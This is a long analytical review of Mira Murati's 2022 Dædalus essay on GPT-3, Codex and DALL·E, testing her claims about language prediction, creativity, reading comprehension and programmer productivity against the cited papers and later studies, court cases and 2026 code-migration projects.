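# Mira Murati's 2022 essay "Language &amp; Coding Creativity"

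## The essay, its setting and how it explains GPT-3

*Language & Coding Creativity*, by Mira Murati, is a twelve-page essay on what large language models can write, program and draw. It appeared in the Spring 2022 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. The essay is mainly about GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020.

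Murati was writing about her own employer's work. The author note, which uses her full first name, Ermira, lists her as Senior Vice President of Research and Product at OpenAI. On 5 May 2022 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in *OpenAI leadership team update* (2022) that she would become chief technology officer. She served briefly as interim chief executive in November 2023, when OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's departure. She left OpenAI in September 2024, and Fortune (2024) described her exit as one of a series of senior departures. She then founded Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

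### The issue and the essay's reception

James Manyika, a former chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute who had just joined Google, edited the issue and invited its 25 essays. His introduction, *Getting AI Right* (Manyika, 2022), came out on 13 April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Five of the issue's ten sections deal with how AI develops and five with its effects on society. Murati's essay is in the section on language and reasoning, along with essays by the computer scientists Christopher Manning and Yejin Choi.

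*Dædalus* had last devoted an issue to AI in 1988, and in it the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked why the journal had not waited until AI achieved something. He thought nobody had an interesting idea of how a general, topic-neutral way of learning might work, and wrote that the time for an issue would come when somebody did. Manyika quotes the passage. Murati does not mention Putnam, but she directly answers his objection with her central claim that a single program, trained only to predict words, can do many different jobs.

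Manyika cites Murati's essay twice, first to show that models trained on text can produce images and software code as well as prose. He later credits Murati with exploring how people might work alongside machines whose output approaches human creativity, and links this to an essay on rethinking work by Microsoft's Kevin Scott. He mainly cites Laura Weidinger and her colleagues on the risks of language models, and discusses Stuart Russell and Iason Gabriel on alignment, which means making a model act as its users or developers intend. Murati also discusses both subjects, but Manyika uses her essay as evidence of what the models can make.

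The Academy's *Bulletin* used it in much the same way. It printed pictures of avocado armchairs with a pointer to Murati's essay, above an interview by Struntz (2022), *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"*. In the interview, Manyika concedes that the issue did not fully explore the governance of AI itself. Murati's essay doesn't fill that gap, since it proposes no rules for who may use these models or how companies should release them. By June 2026 she was arguing publicly that AI has too few structural checks, as Dina reported in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (2026), but the 2022 essay does not take that position.

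Published responses to the essay appear to be few. Wally Boston's *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, a subscriber's blog post about the issue, discusses only the economist Michael Spence's contribution. Manyika also edited the journal's next AI issue, and in his introduction, *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026), he cites the 2022 essays by Scott, Russell and Jeffrey Dean but not Murati's, although he thanks her by name among the people he learned from. With so little published criticism, the best way to test her claims is to compare them with the papers in her endnotes and with later evidence.

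### What Murati argues

The essay opens with a poem about Maxwell's equations that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Pablo Neruda. Murati asks how anyone can teach a machine a language if nobody can write out the rules of language. Children don't need a grammar book, she writes; they absorb patterns and learn what is most likely to make sense in a new situation. She then describes brain cells that respond to the actress Halle Berry, whether a person sees her picture or reads her name. Murati writes that engineers now design machines on a similar logic, and that the machine fills in a blank with the most likely answer.

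Much of the essay depends on this comparison, but Murati gives little support for it. She calls the mechanics of the mind a mystery, but two pages later she writes that human speech "works this same way" as next-word prediction. Her endnote for the Halle Berry cells cites an OpenAI article on neurons in artificial networks. Her only citation on how people learn to speak is Darwin's remark about language as an instinct to acquire an art.

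Her next claim, about generality, is better supported. Developers used to build a separate model for each language task, such as translation or grammar correction, and people had to label the training examples for each one. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a "sentiment neuron" in it, a unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, though nobody had trained the network to do this. Murati takes this as a hint that a network that predicts text well enough also comes to understand language. OpenAI then used a new network design, the transformer, to build the first GPT in 2018, and went on to build larger versions.

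She adds that performance rose "monotonically" with size on all other language tasks. But her source, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports fairly smooth gains on most tasks. It also names several on which even the largest model struggled, including the reading-comprehension tests RACE and QuAC. Murati writes that GPT-3 comes close to human comprehension "on complex reading tests", but her chart covers only CoQA, where GPT-3 did well. It scored 85.0 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer.

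Murati moves from text to code and images. GPT-3 can turn a plain request into a working web page. Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned (trained further) on public code, writes and explains programs. DALL·E, a 2021 model that makes images from text descriptions, draws the avocado armchair. She thinks such tools take over the rote work and leave people free for the creative part, so they do not put designers out of a job.

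Murati then describes GPT-3's limits. It repeats itself and becomes incoherent in long passages, and it has trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. She also lists harms, including bias, misinformation and phishing that are cheaper to produce, and a tendency to give answers that have no basis. Her remedy is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human ratings to follow instructions, and she calls it an important milestone. She closes by asking GPT-3 for a parting thought. Its reply describes a growing tension between human and machine roles in creativity, and the essay ends with a call to embrace AI.

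### From Markov's letters to GPT-3

Murati traces next-word prediction to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. In 1913, by her account, he wrote out the first twenty thousand letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* and compared the rates of vowels and consonants. He showed that the preceding letters change the probability of what comes next. If only the previous letter matters, a model of this kind needs only two numbers, the chance of a vowel after a vowel and after a consonant.

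GPT-3 applies the same idea to tokens, the units of text that a model processes and predicts, each usually a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole text is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given", so the third factor is the probability of the third token given the first two. This factorization is a rule of probability and holds for any text. Models differ in how they estimate the factors and how much preceding text they use. A Markov model uses the previous letter or two. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text it can take into account at once.

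That limit makes it unclear what GPT-3 was responding to at the end of the essay. Murati writes that it was responding to the essay itself, but the essay runs to more than 3,000 words, and the model in the 2020 paper could not have taken in all of it. She does not say what text she gave it.

Counting, which was enough for Markov, doesn't work at this scale. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, about 400 times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training run. Almost every sequence would have a count of zero, even with only two tokens of context. GPT-3 instead calculates probabilities from its parameters, which are numbers set during training. This lets it assign sensible probabilities to sequences that never occurred in the training text.

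Murati's own example shows what context does. Someone walks into a room and begins, "I need a ___". A fairly narrow list of words would fit. If the room is a kitchen covered in mud, the list shrinks further. With invented numbers, the change might look like this:

| Next word | After "I need a" | After "The kitchen is covered in mud. I need a" |
|---|---|---|
| mop | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| towel | 0.010 | 0.15 |
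| bucket | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| break | 0.100 | 0.03 |
| coffee | 0.080 | 0.01 |
| all other words | 0.805 | 0.26 |

The mud makes "mop" 225 times as probable. A person in the kitchen can see the mud, but GPT-3 works only from text. The user therefore has to mention the mud in the prompt, the text given to the model to continue or act on.

To write more than one word, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose "mop" has probability 0.45, "and" follows "mop" with probability 0.2, and "bucket" follows "mop and" with probability 0.6. The continuation "mop and bucket" then has probability 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.054. Murati describes the machine as asking at each step which word is most likely, but the program can instead draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different poem each time.

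During training, the model makes the same kind of prediction on text whose next word is known. If that word is "mop", the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "mop". The penalty is about 6.2 if the probability was 0.002, and about 0.8 if it was 0.45. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across billions of tokens. People don't need to label the text, because it already contains the correct next words.

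Researchers often convert the average penalty into a figure called perplexity. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model tested without task-specific training. This means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

Prediction becomes a general tool when the prompt sets the task. In LAMBADA, one of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, the model must predict the last word of a passage. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 76.2% right. Accuracy rose to 86.4% when Brown and colleagues put several solved fill-in-the-blank items before the question, such as a line about Alice visiting her friend ___, with the answer "Bob". With only one solved item, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none, perhaps because the model needs several examples to pick up the pattern.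 The model's parameters were the same in all three cases.

### Two corrections: parameters and training data

After describing how a person fills in a blank in that experiment, Murati mistakenly writes that in a system like GPT-3 "these blanks are known as parameters". A blank is a position in the text where the model must predict a token, and there is a new one at every step. GPT-3's parameters are the 175 billion numbers it uses to compute each prediction, and they stay fixed while someone uses the model. Murati uses the word correctly a few pages later, when she says that GPT-2, the previous model, has one and a half billion parameters, but a reader relying on her earlier definition would misunderstand that figure.

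Parameter counts have become harder to compare since then. Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, released a model in July 2026 with 975 billion parameters, more than five times GPT-3's total (*Inkling*, 2026). But only 41 billion of them are active at a time, less than a quarter of the number GPT-3 uses for every token.

The other slip concerns the training data. Murati writes that GPT-3 "ingested about one trillion words from the Internet" and cites the GPT-3 paper. In that paper, nearly a trillion words is the size of Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages, before any filtering. Brown and colleagues found the raw collection poor in quality. They kept pages that resembled good reference texts, removed near-duplicates and added other sources. Filtering cut the Common Crawl portion from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The final mixture was as follows:

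| Source | Share of training | Size in tokens | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (linked web pages) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books2 (online books) | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Books1 (online books) | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Many tokens are only parts of words, so the number of words was lower, and Murati's figure is more than three times too high. She gives a better figure on the next page, where she writes of "hundreds of billions" of data points.

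The error matters beyond the total because Murati describes the method as casting a wide net and relying on repetition and volume, while Brown and colleagues were much more selective. They used less than half of the filtered web text in training but went through Wikipedia more than three times, because they judged it the better source.

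## The Neruda poems and the avocado armchair: creativity and understanding

Murati writes that GPT-3's training text included verses by the Chilean poet Pablo Neruda, and she prints two poems that the model wrote in his style. In the first, the speaker praises Maxwell's equations for their "graceful symmetry" and calls them "the music of the spheres, played on a harp made of vacuum". The second is an ode to Planck's equations in lines of two to five words. It describes a tiny but powerful light, identifies it as the photon, and ends by calling it "the equation of everything".

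Murati concludes that the first poem is "brand-new", that it could pass for Neruda's own work, and that the model that wrote it could grasp some of the physics. She doesn't separate these conclusions, and she treats the avocado armchair in the same way. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because a new poem can be bad, and a good one can be written without any grasp of its subject.

### The two poems

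Newness is the easiest of the three to believe, since few odes to Maxwell's equations exist. Checking it would mean searching the training text for matching lines. Brown and colleagues ran a similar search on GPT-3's test questions and flagged any that shared 13 words in a row with the training data. Murati mentions no such search for the poems. Some of their phrasing is old, because "the music of the spheres" is an ancient name for the harmony of the planets.

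The poems' quality is harder to judge because Murati doesn't say how many others there were. Her endnote for the first poem cites Samhan Salahuddin's April 2021 blog post, *A Wild Adventure With GPT-3*. She prints only an excerpt and doesn't say whether anyone edited the text. She gives no source for the second.

This matters because GPT-3's output varied so much. The July 2020 blog post *GPT-3* gave story openings from five runs of each of four slightly different prompts, and warned that small differences in a prompt could radically change the quality of the output. Brown and colleagues were more open about selection than Murati. Their paper includes four uncurated poems in the style of Wallace Stevens, all from the same prompt.

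The poems are weak evidence of understanding. Maxwell's equations describe how electric and magnetic fields arise and change, and imply that light is a wave in those fields that can cross a vacuum. The excerpt mentions light, electricity and vacuum, which are all relevant, but a program could produce those words just by learning which words tend to appear near "Maxwell's equations". Planck's best-known equation, E = hν, gives a photon's energy as a constant times its frequency. The ode mentions neither energy nor frequency. A better test would be to ask GPT-3 what happens to a photon's energy when its frequency doubles.

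The style is more convincing. Neruda wrote many odes in very short lines, and the second poem has that shape. But he wrote in Spanish, and 93% of GPT-3's training text was English by word count, so the model was probably imitating mostly his translators. Murati also writes that GPT-3 produced the first poem "in its own voice", which is an odd description of a pastiche.

### The avocado armchair

In the main text, Murati credits the armchair designs to DALL·E, a model with 12 billion parameters. In the caption, she credits them to a "DALL·E successor" and cites two papers, one on DALL·E and one by Alex Nichol and colleagues on GLIDE, an image model that OpenAI described in December 2021. The successor was therefore probably GLIDE.

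The original DALL·E worked much like GPT-3. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the post that introduced it, explains that the model represented a caption as up to 256 text tokens and a picture as 1,024 image tokens in a 32-by-32 grid. The model generated the image tokens one at a time, each based on the caption and the image tokens before it.

OpenAI disclosed how it selected the pictures in that post. For each caption, the model made 512 images, and a second model, CLIP, scored how well each one fitted the caption. The post showed the top 32. OpenAI picked only the thumbnails and standalone images by hand, but it acknowledged that the ranking could have a "dramatic impact" on quality. If only one image in 100 were a convincing avocado chair, the chance of getting at least one in 512 attempts would be 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or about 99.4%. A model that usually failed could therefore supply a convincing picture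 for a magazine. Murati does not say how many images the successor made for her essay.

There is better evidence that DALL·E improved on earlier systems. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, the 2021 paper on DALL·E, groups of five people compared its pictures with those of an older system, DF-GAN. They voted DALL·E's picture more realistic 90.0% of the time and a better match to the caption 93.3% of the time. But the captions came from a standard collection of everyday photographs, and the voters did not judge furniture designs like the avocado armchair.

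Murati goes further and writes that the designs respect the "implicit constraints of form and functionality" of avocados and chairs. The pictures support the point about form, but they can't show whether a chair would hold a person's weight. They also don't require the model to keep track of several things at once. When a caption has more than one object, the model has to attach each property to the right one, as in OpenAI's example of a hedgehog in a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants. DALL·E tended to mix up the objects' colours as their number grew, and rewording a caption without changing its meaning often left no correct picture.

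DALL·E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, had similar trouble. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper describing the model, reports that it was worse than GLIDE at matching colours to objects, even with only two cubes in two colours. The model generated images from CLIP's numerical summary of a picture's content, and its developers suspected that this summary did not record which colour went with which object. According to *CoBind* (2026), image models can still omit objects, swap colours and reverse positions when given a request as simple as a red cube to the left of a blue sphere. An avocado armchair is a single object, so it would not reveal this weakness.

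### How well GPT-3 could read

Murati's claim about reading comprehension is easier to check. CoQA, the one test in her chart, was GPT-3's best of the five that Brown and colleagues tried. These are its scores with several solved examples in the prompt:

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3 | Best fine-tuned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Answers in a conversation about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 | 5.7 |
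| SQuAD 2.0 | Answers from a passage, if it contains one | 69.8 | 93.0 | 23.2 |
| QuAC | Answers in a teacher–student dialogue | 44.3 | 74.4 | 30.1 |
| RACE-h | Multiple-choice answers from high-school exams | 46.8 | 90.0 | 43.2 |
| DROP | Answers that need counting or arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 | 52.6 |

The RACE-h score is the percentage of correct answers, and the others are F1 scores. If the reference answer is "red barn" and the model writes "old red barn", two of its three words are right and it has missed none of the reference words, so its F1 is 80.

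GPT-3 scored within three points of humans on CoQA, so Murati's claim is fair for that test, but it is wrong as a general statement about complex reading tests. On RACE-h, GPT-3 answered fewer than half the questions correctly, while guessing among the four options would get about 25%.

The comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, since developers had trained the other models specifically for each test. Brown and colleagues also thought the answer formats might explain some of the spread in scores. But GPT-3 had probably seen many of the passages during training. The overlap search flagged more than 90% of the questions in QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. In every case Brown and colleagues inspected, the training data contained the source text but not the question and its answer, so the model could have gained background knowledge but not memorised the answer.

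Murati admits that GPT-3 has trouble with long passages and with the question about cheese in the fridge. Both points come almost directly from the limitations section of the GPT-3 paper, and she deserves credit for including them in an essay about her company's product. But she leaves out a result that bears more directly on language. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, when it had to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. A different prompt might have produced a better score, as the GPT-3 paper cautions about failures in general.

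### Does prediction amount to understanding?

Other contributors to the *Dædalus* issue addressed understanding more directly. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Manning (2022) treats meaning as a matter of degree. He locates a word's meaning in a network of connections between the word and other things, including other words. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one knows part of what the word means, and someone who has only read about shehnai players at a wedding knows another part. By this standard, he has no doubt that language models learn meanings, though often very incomplete ones. On the traditional account, a word's meaning is the set of things in the world that it describes, so a model trained only on text would learn no meanings.

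Agüera y Arcas (2022), a vice president at Google Research, goes further in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, arguing that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". He thinks people should probably stop talking about fake understanding if no test can tell it from the real kind.

His evidence comes from conversations with LaMDA, Google's language model. He told it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and asked what broke. LaMDA answered that the bottle did. When he changed the sentence to a violin dropped on a bowling ball, the answer was the violin. The grammar is the same in both cases, so answering correctly required some knowledge of which things are fragile. He points out that the web is full of descriptions of such accidents.

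He printed only two exchanges, and he chose which ones. But changing one fact and checking whether the answer changes correctly is a much better test than admiring a poem. Murati could have tried this with the armchair by asking for an avocado in the shape of an armchair.

Yejin Choi is more doubtful in her essay on common sense. She describes AI as narrow and brittle because it lacks the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, and the cheese question is a good example. Manning and Choi could both be right about GPT-3, since we would expect a partial network of connections to have gaps. They disagree partly about whether to call the partial network understanding, and partly about whether more data would fill the gaps.

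The philosopher Tobias Rees argues that GPT-3 disrupts the modern idea that only humans have language, and he wants people to stop measuring machines against that idea. The literary scholar Michele Elam asks whose idea of the human gets built into AI. She argues that it carries racialised standards of achievement and expression, and she discusses artists of colour who use AI to challenge them. From her position, asking whether a machine can write like Neruda leaves out the question of who decides what counts as good art.

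### Whether creativity needs an agent

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If creativity is judged only by the product, an avocado armchair may well count as creative.

Philosophers such as Berys Gaut think definitions of this kind leave out agency. Geological pressure can produce a diamond that is unique and valuable, but nobody calls the pressure creative. On this view, a creative person makes something on purpose and judges whether it is any good. GPT-3 did not decide to write about Maxwell, and it did not throw away any drafts. A person chose the subject and the poet, and someone chose which lines to print. Gaut's view would give most of the credit for the poem to those people.

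One answer is that agency doesn't matter and only the work should be judged. Another is that judgement can be built into a system. Agüera y Arcas concedes that language models of the time gave their first attempt as the answer, while novelists revise with a reader in mind. But LaMDA already generated about twenty candidate replies and used the same model to rank and filter them, which he compares to a writer's inner critic. CLIP's ranking of 512 DALL·E images works similarly. In both cases people had set the standard in advance, so someone who thinks agency matters can say that the purpose still comes from people. That argument gets weaker as systems do more of their own planning and revision.

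Murati doesn't settle the matter. She asks how to draw the boundary between the creator and the code, and leaves the question open.

### How readers judge AI writing

Experiments can at least test whether the work is good, and they suggest that selection matters a great deal. Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink ran two experiments, with 830 participants in total, on poems by GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Participants could reliably tell the machine's poems from human ones when the poems were a random sample, but not when people had picked out the best. Murati's Neruda excerpt is more like the hand-picked poems, or at least nothing in her essay rules that out.

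Poems by a later model, ChatGPT, passed as human even though nobody had selected the best ones. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style. Participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm. On the whole they rated the AI poems higher, but they gave poems lower ratings when told that AI had written them. Most of these readers seldom read poetry, and the researchers suspected that they preferred the AI poems because they were easier to follow.

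More practised readers can be harder to please. In a blog post called *The Neruda Factory*, the writer twice asked a later chatbot to imitate Neruda and thought both attempts were bad, but found its imitation of a contemporary poet fine. This is one person's taste, but a larger study found something similar with prose.

In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon compared trained writers with leading AI models at imitating 50 award-winning authors. The 159 readers saw pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16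 for faithfulness to the author's style. This strongly supports the view that a machine can write well in an author's style, at least in short excerpts, when it has been trained on that author's books.

Help from AI may also make people's writing more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some writers had no help, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Six hundred readers then judged the stories. Access to five ideas raised a story's novelty rating by about 8%, and less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more than the unaided ones. Murati expects AI assistants to free people for creative work, and this experiment suggests that each writer could benefit while readers get less variety.

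### Consent and payment

Murati does not ask whether the people whose work trained these models should have a say or be paid, though her examples raise the question. Neruda died in 1973, and his poems are still in copyright in much of the world. Codex learned from programmers' public code, and DALL·E learned from captioned pictures. Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, so the dispute is mainly about copying works for training and about models that reproduce them.

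American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and two federal judges in California applied it to AI companies' use of books in June 2025. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle the piracy claims. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a flood of AI books could ruin the market for human ones. The fine-tuning experiment is directly relevant to that concern. Both were trial-court decisions, which other judges need not follow.

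Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 over Copilot, the coding assistant built on Codex. By mid-2024 the judge had dismissed most of their claims but let them pursue the claim that the companies had violated open-source licences.

In November 2025, two European courts reached different results on different facts. In London, the High Court largely rejected Getty Images' case against the image company Stability AI, finding that a model which stores no copies of the photographs is not itself an infringing copy. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them.

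## Codex and the claim that AI assists workers

Murati argues that AI will take over programmers' rote work but not their jobs, as she does for designers. She expects the gain to come from Codex explaining unfamiliar code, which she says saves "countless hours".

Murati cites no study of working programmers or designers. Her only source on Codex is *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper in which OpenAI introduced the model. She is one of the paper's several dozen authors, and it is much more cautious than her essay.

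### How OpenAI trained and tested Codex

In May 2020 OpenAI collected Python code from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Filtering out files that looked machine-generated or oddly formatted cut the collection from 179 gigabytes to 159. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on the remaining code. To their surprise, starting from a model that had already learned English gave no better results than starting from scratch, though it made training faster. They thought this might be because the code collection was so large.

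The researchers tested Codex on 164 short problems. Each gave the name of a function, which is a small self-contained piece of a program, and a description of what it should do. Codex wrote the code, and a computer ran it against unit tests, which check whether particular inputs produce the right outputs. Each problem had an average of 7.7 tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones.

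Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-3 solved none, although the paper's chart shows this for a 12-billion-parameter version, not the full-sized model. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one working program for 70.2% of them, or 72.3% according to a table in the paper. Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised the one-attempt score to 37.7% and the 100-attempt score to 77.5%.

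The problems were about as hard as easy job-interview questions, and Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of them than Codex. Codex did especially poorly on long instructions. When the researchers chained together simple steps such as "convert the string to lowercase", each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, so three extra steps would leave between an eighth and a twenty-seventh of the original rate. A person who can program two such steps can usually program five.

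### The essay's own figure

The measure behind these scores is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests for a problem. If a model writes n programs and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs are incorrect, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one is correct. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

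Murati's first figure reprints two problems from the paper, with eight attempts at each. The first is to write a function that splits a text into words at commas or spaces, and only one attempt works. Four of the others split only at spaces, so "Hi, my name is John" yields "Hi," with the comma attached. The second is to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and three attempts work. Four of the five failures treat 1 as prime, although the request lists 1 as not prime, and the fifth contains only a note to write the function later.

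| Problem | Correct attempts | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a text into words | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Recognise a prime number | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0.93 |

For the first problem, pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 0.5, because 35 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only failures. For the second it is 1 − 5/70, or about 0.93. Raising the failure rate to the fourth power and subtracting the result from 1 is simpler, but for the first problem it gives 1 − 0.875⁴, or about 0.41, which is too low. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut consistently underestimates the true value.

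According to the caption, the model "is able to come up with the correct solution". This is true if someone can make eight attempts and recognise the right one, but 12 of the 16 programs in the figure are wrong. Murati does label the failures clearly, and she didn't pick flattering examples. The paper's appendix shows eight attempts at each of eight randomly chosen problems, and only 11 of those 64 attempts are correct, a lower rate than for Murati's two problems.

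Much of the work in using Codex is finding the right attempt. The further-trained Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when it made 100 attempts at each and unit tests were used to find a correct one. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. A user with no tests has to read the code and judge it, which is a problem for Murati's claim that these models open up programming to non-programmers.

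### Explaining code

Murati writes that Codex can scan millions of lines of code and describe what each section does. The results in Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex are much weaker than this suggests. They trained a separate version of Codex to describe code and graded 1,640 of its descriptions by hand, ten for each problem. They counted a description as correct if it accurately and uniquely specified what the code did. Only 20.3% of the descriptions passed, compared with 32.2% of the programs that a similar model wrote at the same settings.

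Some descriptions left out an important detail, such as rounding to two decimal places. Others were based on a function's name and described an unrelated problem. The model had also learned programmers' habits, and one description read "I just found this function online."

The grading was strict, and a partial description can still help a programmer find their way around. But the descriptions covered only single short functions. When OpenAI launched Codex for developers in August 2021, it said the model's memory could hold 14 kilobytes of Python, which is a few hundred lines. Codex could have processed millions of lines only in small pieces, without connecting distant parts of the code.

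Chen and colleagues also warned that users might rely too much on Codex, which could suggest code that looked right but did something else. They thought novices were especially at risk. A programmer new to a project faces a similar risk, because someone who needs the code explained may not notice when the explanation is wrong.

### What the Codex paper predicted about jobs

The paper's main section on jobs is brief and cautious. Chen and colleagues thought Codex might make software somewhat cheaper to produce, but that the effect would be limited because engineers also spend time talking to colleagues, writing designs and upgrading existing software. They expected larger effects as the models improved.

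The appendix to the Codex paper raises the possibility that better tools could displace some programmers and change the "power dynamics" of the work. The tools might also only appear to improve efficiency, if programmers spent the time they saved writing code on checking sloppier code. On the hopeful side, the appendix mentions new jobs for people skilled at working with the models, and easier entry into the field. Murati's essay includes most of the hopeful points but leaves out the risks.

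### From short functions to whole programs

By 2026 models could do far more than the Codex of Murati's essay, and upgrading existing software was one of the things they did best. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which owns it.

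Sumner first used Claude to work out rules for translating one language into the other, and tried them on three files before moving on to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for faults, seeing only the new code and not the first copy's reasoning. About 64 copies ran at once at the peak. Early on, they undid one another's work until Sumner restricted the commands they could use. Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks, then showed what still needed fixing.

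This is Figure 1's method on a huge scale, with programs that generate code, test it and try again. It has the same weakness, since tests catch only the faults they cover. The new version passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team later fixed. One came from a line that looked the same in both languages, but Rust left it out of the finished program.

GitHub similarly used Copilot to move the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks, with people reviewing the changes. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's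 estimate that it took $120,000 in AI use and three weeks of his own time.

Engineer's Codex points out that AI is unusually well suited to rewriting software because the old program shows what the new one should do. The hard part is preserving behaviour that nobody wrote down. In *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), a programmer recalls that when he moved his blogging software to a new system years earlier, old web addresses and existing passwords had to keep working. A new product has no old version to copy, so someone still has to decide what it should do.

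The two projects have different implications for jobs. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun by hand, and writes, "We never would've done that." If so, using Claude for the rewrite took no work away from engineers. Toub, whom Downie quotes, estimates that the other project would have taken a whole team a year or two, and says that one developer did most of it in a few months while the others added features. That team got more done with the same people, but another company might use the same tools to hire fewer.

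### Do the tools save time?

Early experiments had conflicting results. Sida Peng and colleagues found that programmers with Copilot finished an assigned task 55.8% faster than those without it. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) describes the evidence since then as mixed and warns that the amount of code a tool generates is not a meaningful measure of success.

The best-known contrary result comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The 95% confidence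 interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the developers were clearly wrong to think AI had saved them time. Testimonials about saved hours, including Murati's, are therefore weak evidence that AI makes people faster.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no change. Developers' reluctance to work without AI was also a problem for the trial. Many refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty by hand.

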